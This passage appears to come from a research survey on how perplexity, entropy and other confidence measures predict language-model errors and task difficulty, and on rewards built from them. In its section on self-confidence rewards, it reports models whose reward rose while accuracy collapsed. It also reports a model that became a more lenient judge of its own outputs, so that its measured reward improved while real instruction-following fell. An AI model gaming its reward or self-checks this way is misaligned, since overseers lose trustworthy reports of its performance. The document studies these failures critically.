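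### Familiar wording and difficult procedures

These results partly support perplexity as a measure of difficulty. Improbable answers were harder for GPT-4, so ranking the messages by the perplexity of their correct answers would probably have predicted many of its failures. But the decoding procedure was equally difficult for every message, so the ranking would not have shown which messages took more work to decode.

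Perplexity can be low even when the model completely fails to carry out the procedure. Suppose a program is scoring the last word of the correct answer, "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning". The model sees all the preceding words, so it can give "beginning" a high probability without decoding a single letter. In "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?", the preceding words give almost no help, so the model has to use the coded message.

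McCoy and colleagues separated the two effects by varying one at a time. They used three sets of sentences to change how common the answer was while keeping the procedure fixed. They also changed the procedure by encoding the same sentences with a shift of 2, which is no harder in principle than rot-13 but about 60 times rarer on the internet. GPT-4 decoded rot-13 much better. For example, it decoded "Well, if they don't come, so be it" perfectly from rot-13 but turned the shift-of-2 version into "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it".

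Familiarity with the procedure affected arithmetic too. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply the same number by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2.

### Tests on reasoning models

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of their earlier tests on an early version of OpenAI's o1, a model trained to work through problems before answering. It did much better than earlier models, but its accuracy still depended on how probable the wording of the answer was. On shift ciphers, accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable.

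o1 also tended to use more tokens before answering when the correct answer was improbable, on all four tasks where the researchers varied this. Token counts sometimes differed even when accuracy was nearly the same. For example, o1 was right 100% of the time when it formed acronyms from the first letters of words, and 99.9% of the time when it used the second letters, a much rarer task. But the rarer task took far more tokens.

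On the original tests, o1 did about equally well on common and rare versions of the same procedure. To check whether those tests were too easy, McCoy and colleagues made some of them harder, and found that o1 did visibly better on the common version only when the task was hard enough to cause errors. When o1 sorted words that all began with the letter "i", it did substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse. When it decoded shifted text, it did about equally well with shifts of 13 and 12 on probable sentences, but better with the more common shift of 13 on less probable ones.

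Results on later models are less consistent. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) used sentences with several nested clauses. Some sentences described plausible events and others implausible ones. At the sixth level of complexity, a Claude model without reasoning answered 18.0% of the hard questions correctly for plausible sentences and 15.6% for implausible ones. With reasoning, the figures were 58.8% and 60.8%, so the small advantage of plausible sentences disappeared.

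On easy questions at the same level, reasoning raised Claude's accuracy by 48.9 points for implausible sentences and by 13.7 for plausible ones, but Gemini and DeepSeek models gained more on the plausible sentences. Even without reasoning, plausibility didn't always help. On hard questions about the simplest sentences, Claude scored 44.5% when the sentences were plausible and 51.2% when the sentences were implausible. This study is only indirect evidence about the perplexity of answers, because it varied the sentences the models read, whereas the cipher tests varied the answers they had to write.

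## Answers that follow written reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and this changes what the answer's perplexity measures. Once a model has written "so the total is 42", it gives "42" a probability near 1 in its final answer, whether or not the total is right. The answer's perplexity then mostly measures whether the answer agrees with the reasoning.

### Three perplexities for one response

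Suppose a cook has six boxes of eight eggs and breaks five. The number left is 43, but a model writes "6 × 8 = 47, and 47 − 5 = 42, so the total is 42". There are three things to score:

- **The answer without reasoning.** The researcher asks for a direct answer and scores only that.
- **The answer after reasoning.** The researcher scores the same answer with the written reasoning in the context.
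- **The reasoning itself.** The researcher scores the tokens that lead up to the answer.

With invented probabilities, the perplexities could look like this:

| What is scored | "42" (wrong) | "43" (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer without reasoning | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| Answer after the reasoning above | 1.01 | 200 |

The model slightly prefers the right answer without reasoning, but is almost certain of the wrong one after the faulty reasoning. If the reasoning has 20 tokens, with a probability of 0.1 for "47" and 0.95 for each of the others, its perplexity is 1.18. The low probability of "47", where the mistake happened, is the only sign of the error.

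The probability that the model ends up with a given answer depends on all the reasoning it might have written:

p(answer) = Σ p(reasoning) × p(answer | reasoning)

where the sum runs over every possible piece of reasoning. Suppose 70% of the model's attempts reach 43 and 30% reach 42, and each attempt then gives its own conclusion a probability of 0.99. Every answer has a perplexity of 1.01, but the model is right only about 70% of the time. The uncertainty is in the choice between lines of reasoning, so it shows up when someone samples several attempts and compares their answers.

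### How reasoning weakens the ranking of answers

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, measured this effect in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In one example, a model answered 3 inches both with and without reasoning, when the right answer was 2. As the model settled on 3 in its reasoning, its confidence in that answer rose sharply.

One study compared a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters answering directly, the same model told to reason first, and a version specially trained to reason. The table shows the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR; 0 is random and 1 is perfect) for perplexity and for agreement among ten sampled answers.

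| Questions | Perplexity, direct answer | Perplexity, told to reason | Perplexity, reasoning model | Agreement, direct answer | Agreement, reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 0.711 | 0.211 | 0.089 | 0.525 | 0.223 |
| General knowledge (OK-VQA) | 0.498 | 0.176 | 0.071 | 0.436 | 0.502 |
| Expert subjects (MMMU-Pro) | 0.450 | 0.123 | 0.357 | 0.107 | 0.455 |
| Mathematics (MathVista) | 0.406 | 0.178 | −0.050 | 0.345 | 0.767 |

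On the mathematics questions, reasoning raised accuracy from 63.6% to 80.3% but made perplexity useless for finding the remaining errors. On pet breeds, the ranking by perplexity also got much worse, even though accuracy fell slightly. Reasoning can't have caused that result by removing the easy errors and leaving only those that are hard to detect.

Welch and colleagues tested the cause on 3,900 general-knowledge questions where the model's final answer also appeared in its reasoning. They masked every mention of the answer in the reasoning and scored the same answers again. Perplexity's PRR had fallen from 0.469 without reasoning to 0.075 with it, and masking raised it to 0.436. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.146. On the mathematics questions, random masking substantially damaged the ranking, so the test is less clear there.

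Repeating the answer within the reasoning raised confidence, even when the answer was wrong. The length of the reasoning was not the cause, because longer reasoning went with lower confidence.

### Reasoning models from different providers

Answers that follow written reasoning don't always look certain. In the single-letter test by Müller and colleagues, the reasoning models wrote out their reasoning before giving the letter. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral committed to one option early and put nearly all the probability on one letter. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 weighed several options in their reasoning, and their letter probabilities stayed spread out. These two models were calibrated about as well as the base models or better, but their reasoning was much longer.

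The differences were more closely tied to the provider than to the model's size or architecture. Müller and colleagues hypothesize that training design is the most plausible cause, including which reasoning the developers rewarded and which examples they used. Mistral's instruction-tuned models had avoided the collapse that affected Magistral, so the provider alone doesn't explain it.

The Qwen3 result doesn't necessarily contradict the poor rankings from Qwen's vision model, because the Qwen3 study measured calibration rather than ranking and used a different kind of answer. The vision model's perplexity performed best on MMMU-Pro, where the answers were single tokens, as in the Qwen3 study.

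### Forking tokens

If the answer's perplexity is a poor measure of the reasoning, an obvious alternative is to measure the perplexity of the reasoning itself. This is also problematic, because most tokens in the reasoning are very easy to predict from the text before them.

In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B solve problems from the AIME mathematics competition and measured the entropy at more than a million token positions. At about half of them, entropy was below 0.01, so the next token was practically certain. Only 20% had an entropy above 0.672, which is about the entropy of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

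The tokens with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "because", "suppose" and "assume". They tend to appear where the reasoning could change direction or introduce an assumption, so the researchers call them forking tokens. The tokens with the lowest entropy were mostly word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions, which complete something already started.

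To check whether the forks matter, Wang and colleagues changed the sampling temperature separately for forking tokens and for the rest. Lowering it at the forks hurt accuracy much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it worked far better at the forks than elsewhere, where it could produce nonsense.

They also ran reinforcement learning that updated the model using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. A base model with 32 billion parameters scored 11.0 points higher on AIME 2025 this way than when trained on all tokens, and one with 14 billion scored 4.8 points higher. The two methods did about equally well with 8 billion parameters. Training on only the other 80% of tokens made results much worse.

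Averaging over the whole text dilutes the effect of the forks. Suppose a solution has 800 tokens with a probability of 0.99 each and 200 forks where the chosen token has a probability of 0.5. If the model instead chooses a token with a probability of 0.1 at ten of the forks, the perplexity rises only from 1.16 to 1.18.

Scoring only the forks would still not solve the problem. High entropy at a fork shows that the reasoning could have gone another way, but not that it went wrong. For example, a model may give "however" and "wait" similar probabilities when both lead to the right answer. It may also give a high probability to a wrong number between two forks, which the score would leave out.

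### Scoring the weakest part of the reasoning

A compromise is to look for long stretches of low confidence. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, argue that an average over the whole solution can mask a breakdown at one step. Their method, DeepConf, starts from a confidence score for each token position:

token confidence = −(1/k) × Σ ln p(candidate)

where the sum runs over the k most likely candidates. Unlike perplexity, this score is high when the model is certain, because the runners-up then have tiny probabilities. DeepConf averages it over a sliding window of up to 2,048 tokens and judges a solution by its least confident windows. Another version uses only the last 2,048 tokens.

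The researchers sampled 512 solutions per problem and chose the final answer by vote. The table compares an ordinary majority vote with votes weighted by confidence. The last two columns count only the 10% of solutions with the highest confidence.

| Model and competition | Majority vote | Average confidence | Least confident windows, top 10% | Final section, top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.3% | 82.3% | 87.5% | 87.4% |
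| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6% | 69.9% | 79.5% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0% | 97.1% | 98.1% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 90.5% | 88.9% |

The gains were large for DeepSeek-8B, but filtering made GPT-OSS-120B worse on HMMT, another mathematics competition. Part of the gain may come from discarding 90% of the solutions, because the results for average confidence use all 512.

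A later test suggests that solution length explains at least some of these results. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, sampled 16 solutions to each of 500 mathematics problems from a model with 1.5 billion parameters and compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. The confidence of the weakest window had an AUROC of 0.585 on MATH500 and 0.625 on GSM8K. Preferring shorter solutions did better on MATH500, at 0.715, and about as well on GSM8K, at 0.636. Correcting for length reduced the confidence score's AUROC to 0.486 and 0.520, no better than guessing.

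The reason is partly statistical. Confidence drifts slowly up and down, so a longer solution is more likely to include a low stretch. Mallappa confirmed this by tracking individual solutions as they grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens. On MATH500, the confidence of the weakest window fell by 0.74 on average, but by only 0.15 when the same token scores were shuffled.

Confidence also dropped sharply at words such as "Wait" and recovered over about 50 tokens, in both right and wrong solutions. Wrong solutions contained slightly more of these words, 6.7 per thousand tokens on MATH500 compared with 5.8 in right ones. The test used one small model, and only 31 of the MATH500 problems had both right and wrong solutions. There might still be a benefit for larger models on harder problems, but any such claim needs a comparison with length alone.

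### Rewarding reasoning with a reference answer

The effect that makes the perplexity of a model's own answer unreliable makes the perplexity of the reference answer more informative. In the egg example, "43" had a perplexity of 200 after the faulty reasoning, but sound reasoning would have brought it close to 1. The probability of a reference answer after reasoning therefore measures whether the reasoning led to the correct answer.

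In 2025, two groups used the probability of a reference answer after written reasoning to train models on questions that are hard to grade automatically. One of the methods is VeriFree, from *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The model writes its reasoning, the program appends the reference answer, and the reward is the probability the model assigns to that whole answer.

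If only one exact text counts as correct, this reward equals the average result of ordinary grading. Suppose that after its reasoning, the model gives the reference answer a probability of 0.8. Ordinary grading of one sampled answer gives a reward of 1 in 80% of cases and 0 in the rest, while VeriFree gives 0.8 every time, which makes the training signal less noisy.

VeriFree also trains the model to write the reference answer, weighted by the same probability. Zhou and colleagues explain why the weight matters with an example in which the model's reasoning ends in "a total of 7 apples" but the right answer is 6. Training the model at full weight to write "6" after this text would teach it to ignore its own reasoning. Because "6" has a very low probability at that point, the example has little effect under VeriFree.

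Researchers trained Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions, all with answers shorter than seven tokens. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose from 59.8% to 67.2%. The score was 65.9% when a separate model graded the answers. During training, the average probability of the reference answer had a correlation of 0.82 with MMLU-Pro accuracy. That correlation comes from successive stages of a single model, so it doesn't show that the measure can compare different models.

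Yu and colleagues designed RLPR to work with longer answers as well:

1. Have the model write reasoning and an answer, eight times for each question.
2. Replace each answer with the reference answer and record the probability of each of its tokens.
3. Take the arithmetic mean of these probabilities.
4. Subtract the same mean for the reference answer without any reasoning, and set negative results to 0.
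5. Drop questions on which the eight rewards hardly differ, since these are probably too easy or too hard to teach the model anything.

Suppose the reference answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 after the reasoning, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 without it. The means are 0.8 and 0.3, so the reward is the difference, 0.5. The subtraction keeps the model from getting a high reward for an answer that was already likely without the reasoning.

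The table shows accuracy after training Qwen2.5-7B. TheoremQA and Minerva test university-level science and mathematics, and the last column is an average over seven benchmarks.

| Training reward | MMLU-Pro | TheoremQA | Minerva | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 45.3% | 41.4% | 37.6% | 40.9% |
| Rule-based checker | 55.1% | 52.2% | 54.9% | 52.6% |
| Model checker (General Reasoner) | 55.4% | 52.1% | 51.7% | 52.0% |
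| VeriFree | 53.8% | 47.6% | 49.0% | 49.4% |
| RLPR | 56.0% | 55.4% | 56.5% | 53.6% |

RLPR beat the rule-based checker by only one point on average for this model, but by 3.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Yu and colleagues reran VeriFree themselves because Zhou's group had published results only for Qwen3, so RLPR's lead over VeriFree is less certain than if an independent group had run both.

Accuracy on TheoremQA fell from 55.4% to 52.7% without the subtraction, and to 52.5% when no questions were dropped. Replacing the mean with the likelihood of the whole answer lowered it to 33.5%, because one improbable token can then reduce the reward to almost nothing. VeriFree limits this problem by using only short answers.

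### Agreement with human judges

A reward is useful only if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Yu and colleagues had people judge eight responses to each of 50 general questions and 50 mathematics questions. Every question had both right and wrong responses. *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi's October 2026 review of 58 studies, reports AUROCs on the general questions of about 0.90 for RLPR's reward, 0.61 for a rule-based checker and 0.69 for a model checker.

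The rule-based checker did badly mainly because it rejected right answers that were worded unexpectedly. If a checker never accepts a wrong answer, an AUROC of 0.61 means it accepts only 22% of the right ones. On mathematics, where answers have a more predictable form, the rule-based checker reached 0.95 and the model checker 0.92, so there was much less room for improvement.

Gupta and Joshi note that probability rewards give too little credit to correct paraphrases of the reference answer. They interpret VeriFree as trading one kind of error for another, because it avoids a model checker's tendency to accept wrong answers but is as strict as exact matching. When Zhou's group added equivalent correct answers to a set of mathematics questions, the results improved only slightly. Mathematical answers can be worded in relatively few ways, though, so this result is weak evidence about other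 subjects.

*DARL* (2026) addresses the problem by rewarding varied answers that are consistent with the reference. It scored 1.8 points higher than RLPR on GPQA, 1.2 on Minerva and 7.0 on AIME 2024. The AIME gain is about two problems, since the exam has only 30 a year. Gupta and Joshi also warn that the same method gets different scores in papers that use different graders for the final evaluation.

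### Rewarding a model's own confidence

Some researchers reward the model without using a reference answer. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares several rewards that depend only on the model's own output. One is the average log-probability per token of the response, and maximizing it minimizes the response's perplexity. Others use the probability of the whole response, its average entropy, or agreement with the majority of sampled answers.

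For a base model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on about 17,000 mathematics problems, rewarding the majority answer initially matched or beat training with the correct answers on three competition benchmarks. As training continued, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Even with the most stable settings found, performance collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

The reason is that these rewards strengthen whatever the model already prefers. He and colleagues show this for the majority reward. If the majority answer has probability p, the strongest possible effect of one update is

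new p = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where a larger β keeps the model closer to its earlier behaviour. With β = 1, a probability of 0.60 rises to 0.80, then 0.92, then 0.97. Real updates are smaller, but they push in the same direction, and nothing in the formula depends on whether the answer is right.

To check this, researchers trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, with average log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases, training only made the model more certain of its original answer, right or wrong. In two cases the answer changed from wrong to right, and in one from right to wrong. After such training, low perplexity on the model's own answers is no longer evidence that they are right, because training has lowered it for right and wrong answers alike.

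The rewards also failed in ways that follow from the biases described earlier. Rewarding the probability of the whole response produced very short answers, while rewarding average log-probability or low average entropy led the model to pad its answers with repetitive text. The majority reward and a reward for sharply peaked predictions deteriorated more slowly.

When He and colleagues trained the model on single problems where its most confident attempt was usually wrong, it still learned to solve two other problems that it had previously got wrong. They suggest that sharpening helps on problems where the model's most confident attempt is already right, even if its most confident attempt at the training problem is wrong.

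Gupta and Joshi report larger gains on small sets of problems. In one study, training on majority answers raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, although the model may have seen some of the problems before. In another study, average accuracy stayed level or rose even though models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained the ability to solve only 0.7%.

Asking a model to judge its own answers, instead of using its token probabilities, can fail in a similar way. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on its own verdicts about whether its responses met a list of requirements. Within 400 steps, the measured reward improved because the model had become a more lenient judge, while its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 73.9% to 55.1%.

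Limited outside checking can prevent much of this. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, training rewarded the majority answer only if a proof checker confirmed it. Across nine benchmarks, one model trained this way averaged 35.40%, compared with 35.56% for training with the correct answers. In another study, obtaining correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse, but only when the researchers selected those problems deliberately rather than at random.

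## Perplexity compared with other measures of difficulty

Several other measures predict a model's errors better than perplexity does, but most of them need correct solutions, graded answers or access to the model's internal states. How well perplexity measures difficulty depends on the definition of difficulty.

### Three meanings of difficulty

A task can be difficult because a particular model usually fails at it, because people rate it as hard, or because it takes many steps. The same task can be difficult in one of these senses and easy in another. Suppose a small model has to multiply two eight-digit numbers. A teacher would rate the problem as easy because children learn the method at primary school, but the method takes 64 single-digit multiplications and many additions. The model's pass rate might be 0% if it has to answer at once, 40% if it can write out its working and 100% if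 it can use a calculator.

Unlike human ratings and step counts, the pass rate describes a particular model in a particular setup. Perplexity also depends on the model and the context, so the pass rate is the natural standard to judge it by. Human ratings and step counts are useful substitutes for the pass rate only if they agree with it, which they often don't.

Goncharov, Vyazhev and colleagues (2025), in *Complexity-aware fine-tuning*, tested two other measures of difficulty on MMLU-Pro. They asked a large model whether each question needed a low, medium or high number of reasoning steps, and what level of education it required. They then measured how well these ratings predicted the errors of four other models that answered directly. The AUROC averaged about 0.55 for reasoning steps and 0.52 for education level, barely better than guessing. The entropy of each model's own one-token answer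 predicted errors better, with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.80. A three-level rating is a crude way to count steps, so an exact count might do better.

### Human ratings and model performance

In *How Hard is Math?*, Helzerman, Wilson and McLeman (2026) compared experts' difficulty ratings of competition problems with the way models solved them. They gave six models 1,000 problems from each of two collections, HARP and Omni-MATH. None of the models had been trained to reason at length. The table shows how much of the variation in the ratings each measure explained.

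| Measure | HARP | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability of the solution's tokens | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Lowest log-probability of any token | 7.5% | 6.1% |
| Length of the problem | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| Whether the model was right | 13.5% | 4.7% |
| Length of the model's solution | 17.5% | 6.4% |
| All of these, and whether the problem had a coded diagram | 30.2% | 18.4% |

Log-perplexity, which is the average log-probability with its sign reversed, explained only about 1% of the variation in the difficulty ratings. The probability of the least likely token was more informative, and on HARP the length of the solution was more informative still. Even the models' success agreed only weakly with the ratings.

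The disagreement was clearest on 360 problems from the Putnam Competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates. The experts rated these problems at three adjacent levels near the top of the scale. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.80 with human competitors' scores, but the models' accuracy was about the same at all three levels. The narrow range of levels can't fully explain this, because the human scores correlated with the ratings over the same range.

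Some of the models may have seen published solutions, which would make those problems easier for them but not for the competitors. The automatic grader also agreed with human graders only 86% of the time, and its mistakes could hide a weak trend. Whatever the reason, human ratings poorly predicted which Putnam problems these models would solve.

### Distance from correct solutions

Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, studied the narrower question of which of many versions of one problem a model will get wrong. They used templates, which are problems with blanks for names, numbers and objects. In one template, someone peels and cooks a quantity of food. Each version changes the cook, the food and the numbers, but the solution follows the same steps.

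The problems came from 100 templates in each of three datasets: GSM-Symbolic (school mathematics), FinChain (finance) and EngTrace (engineering). Each template was used to generate 1,000 versions, for a total of 100,000 problems per dataset. The models were given five solved examples and then wrote out a solution with greedy decoding.

The researchers expected a wrong solution to look unlike correct solutions to other versions of the same problem. They collected up to 200 of the model's correct solutions per template and used two main measures of a solution's distance from them.

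The edit distance between two solutions is the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer solution. For example, "8 + 5 = 13" and "8 + 4 = 12" differ in two of five tokens, so their distance is 0.4. Each new solution is assigned its distance to the most similar correct solution.

The other measure uses the model's internal states, the lists of numbers it computes while processing each token. The researchers averaged these lists over the whole solution, at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, and calculated the Mahalanobis distance:

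distance = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

where h is the average state for the new solution, μ is the mean for the correct solutions, and Σ describes how the correct solutions vary. With a single number instead of a list, this is the squared number of standard deviations from the mean. If correct solutions have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, a new solution at 16 has a distance of 9.

The table shows how well each measure separated wrong from right solutions by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (AUROC).

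| Measure | School mathematics | Finance | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the question | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Perplexity of the solution | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Average entropy over the solution | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Edit distance from correct solutions | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Internal-state distance from correct solutions | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

Perplexity was no better than guessing, while both distances were clearly useful. This is partly because Mondorf and colleagues calculated AUROC within each template and then averaged the results. This test is harder than the usual one because telling easy templates from hard ones doesn't improve a measure's AUROC.

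Suppose a model solves 95 of 100 versions of one template, always with a perplexity of 1.05, and 50 of 100 versions of another, always with a perplexity of 1.30. Within each template, right and wrong solutions have the same perplexity, so its AUROC for telling them apart is 0.5. If we pool all 200 solutions, the AUROC rises to 0.78, because most of the errors come from the harder template, which has the higher perplexity. The results therefore show only that perplexity did not identify the harder versions of a problem, and it may still identify which problems are harder.

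Perplexity performed similarly or worse with six other models. Across all seven models and three datasets, the AUROC ranged from 0.28 to 0.52 for the solution's perplexity and from 0.67 to 0.91 for the internal-state distance. The lowest value, 0.28 for Phi-4 on school mathematics, is far below the chance level of 0.5, which means that wrong solutions usually had lower perplexity than right ones.

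For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on school mathematics, the result for perplexity was in the wrong direction (0.32), while the result for average entropy was in the right one (0.68). The length bias described earlier is unlikely to explain this on its own, because it also affects average entropy.

The distances have an advantage over perplexity because they use correct solutions to almost the same problem. Most new questions have no such solutions available. The distances also work less well with correct solutions from other sources. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on school mathematics, the AUROC of the edit distance fell from 0.78 to 0.70 with the templates' own worked solutions, and to between 0.66 and 0.68 with solutions by other models.

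### Searching for hard versions of a problem

Mondorf and colleagues also used the internal-state distance to search for versions that would make a model fail. The search changes one blank at a time, keeps the 16 versions with the largest distance and repeats this for 15 rounds. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, accuracy was 17.6% lower on the versions the search tried than on the original problems, compared with 9.7% lower on random versions. For Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, the drops were 9.0% and 2.2%.

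In one template, a child writes out an alphabet several times. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct solved a version that mentioned "the arabic abjad (with 28 letters)". In a version with a much larger distance, the child wrote "the alphabet" nine times in full and half of it once, then rewrote everything. The model answered 1,014 instead of 494. This version doesn't state the number of letters, so solving it also requires knowing that number. Some of the difficulty the search finds may come from such differences and not only from changes in wording.

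The distance also helped in choosing training data. The researchers took versions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had got wrong and divided them into thirds by distance. Accuracy on new school mathematics templates rose from 69.3% to 72.9% after training on the nearest third, and to 83.0% after training on the farthest third. On finance problems, training on the middle and farthest thirds worked about equally well.

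### Predicting human ratings from internal states

Internal states can also be useful before a model writes anything. Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, trained a probe to predict how people had rated mathematics problems in a dataset called DeepMath. The probe is a linear formula:

predicted rating = w · h + b

where h is the model's internal state at the last token of the question, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The table shows the rank correlation of the predictions with the human ratings, and that of the entropy of the first token's prediction. The last two columns show partial correlations, which measure what remains after removing the effect of other variables.

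| Model | Probe | Entropy | Probe, after removing entropy, length and topic | Entropy, after removing the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.29 | −0.08 |

For Qwen, the probe's correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.10 after the corrections. The published figures imply that removing entropy alone would leave a correlation of about 0.79, so entropy can't account for most of the fall. Token count had almost no correlation with the ratings (0.002), so the likely cause is topic. The probe may mostly have learned that people rate some branches of mathematics as harder than others, which would be little help in judging which of two geometry problems is harder.

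The comparison also puts entropy at a disadvantage, because only the probe was trained on human ratings. The first token of a written solution is often a routine opening such as "To" or "Let", so its entropy may reflect how the model usually begins. The entropy of that token is also different from the perplexity of the answer.

The probe did less well on MATH500, whose problems have difficulty ratings from 1 to 5. Without further training, its correlation with those ratings was 0.47 for Qwen, 0.41 for Llama and 0.25 for the DeepSeek model. Lee and colleagues also applied the probe during a solution and found that it gave high difficulty scores to numbers, where entropy was mostly near 0. A model can be almost certain of the next digit even where a wrong digit would make the result wrong.

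This probe predicts human ratings of difficulty, which can differ from a model's own success, as the Putnam results show. To predict a model's errors, one would have to train the probe on that model's graded answers instead.

### The perplexity of the question

The perplexity of a question measures how predictable its wording is, which can differ from how hard the question is to answer. "How many prime numbers are there between one million and two million?" is in plain English but takes a long calculation. "Yon bairn hath twa apples and eateth ane. How many bide?" has unusual wording but is easy for any model that understands it. The perplexity of an answer at least depends on what the model does with the question.

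In the tests by Mondorf and colleagues, the perplexity of the question had an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.54 for every model and dataset. The versions of each template have similar wording, so there was little difference for perplexity to detect.

The question's perplexity did slightly better across unrelated questions. In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) tested three models on trivia, science questions and GSM8K's school mathematics problems. The AUROC of the question's perplexity ranged from 0.53 to 0.62 and was lowest on mathematics. For Qwen-14B on GSM8K, the AUROC was 0.54 for the question's perplexity and 0.655 for the answer's.

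Chen and colleagues proposed a better way to judge a question before answering it. They ask the model whether it can answer the question accurately, and read the probability of "Yes" at several layers and tokens. Their score, Internal Confidence, is a weighted average of these probabilities, with the most weight on the last layer and the last token. On the same GSM8K test, its AUROC was 0.668, about the same as that of the answer's perplexity. It took 0.3 seconds per question instead of 9.8, mainly because the model didn't have to write a solution. This speed is useful when a system has to decide whether to send a question to a larger model.

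Toborek, Müller and Bauckhage (2026), in *Four Quadrants of Difficulty*, explain why a question's perplexity is a weak signal of difficulty. They classify measures by whether they come from people or from a model, and by whether they depend on the task. The perplexity of the input comes from a model and does not depend on the task. Sentence length and readability do not depend on the task either, but they come from people's ideas about language. Disagreement between human annotators depends on the task, as does a model's loss while it learns the task.

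They compared all four kinds on SNLI, a dataset in which people and models judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The perplexity of the sentences had almost no correlation with how often annotators disagreed or how hard the examples were for three small models to learn. Together, the measures that ignore the task explained less than 5% of the variation in disagreement and less than 10% of the variation in the learning measures. Disagreement and learning difficulty did correlate with each other. The models were BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, all from 2018 or 2019, and difficulty here meant difficulty in training, so the result applies only indirectly to the errors of a finished chat model.

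### Using the whole entropy trace

Perplexity reduces an answer to a single average. In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) kept more information by recording a trace of the entropy at each token in the answer. They summarized each trace with statistics such as its mean, maximum, spread and sum. The table shows the AUROC of some of these statistics on three mathematics benchmarks.

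| Model and score | MATH | GSM8K | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini, perplexity | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, average entropy | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, summed entropy | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| gpt-oss-20B, perplexity | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| gpt-oss-20B, average entropy | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| gpt-oss-20B, total negative log-probability | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
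| gpt-oss-20B, summed entropy | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

For gpt-oss-20B, as for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, perplexity tended to be lower for wrong solutions than for correct ones on two benchmarks where average entropy was useful. The best scores were sums over a solution's tokens. Total negative log-probability uses the same token probabilities as perplexity but doesn't divide by length, and it did almost as well as summed entropy. The improvement over perplexity therefore came largely from not dividing by length, probably because wrong solutions were longer. A limit of 2,048 tokens per solution may have strengthened the effect, because a solution that reached the limit without an answer would have a large sum and count as wrong.

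No single statistic was best in every case, so Memoli Buffa and Del Corro trained a small classifier on several of them, using graded answers from one easy and one hard benchmark. They then used it to estimate the accuracy of nine models on eight other benchmarks. The average error was between 3 and 15 percentage points, depending on the model.

The estimates were more reliable for a whole benchmark than for single answers, because random errors cancel out in an average. If each predicted probability is off by 0.3 in a random direction, the average over 400 answers is off by only about 0.015. A developer could use such a classifier to notice that a model performs poorly on one kind of request, even if the classifier can't identify which answers are wrong.

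The method was less dependable on open-ended requests. The researchers trained the classifier on quality scores that another model had given to chat responses, then tested it on kinds of request that were not in its training data. The estimates tracked the scores closely for four of the nine models, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.91, but the correlations for the other five were not distinguishable from zero. Summed entropy, one of the best measures on mathematics, was nearly useless on these requests.

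### Sorting training data

A rough measure of difficulty can be good enough for choosing training data, where a few misplaced examples do little harm. Goncharov and colleagues had two small models answer MMLU-Pro questions with a single token and sorted the questions into thirds by the entropy of that token. They trained each model on the correct answers alone for the two easier thirds, and on a larger model's worked solutions for the hardest third.

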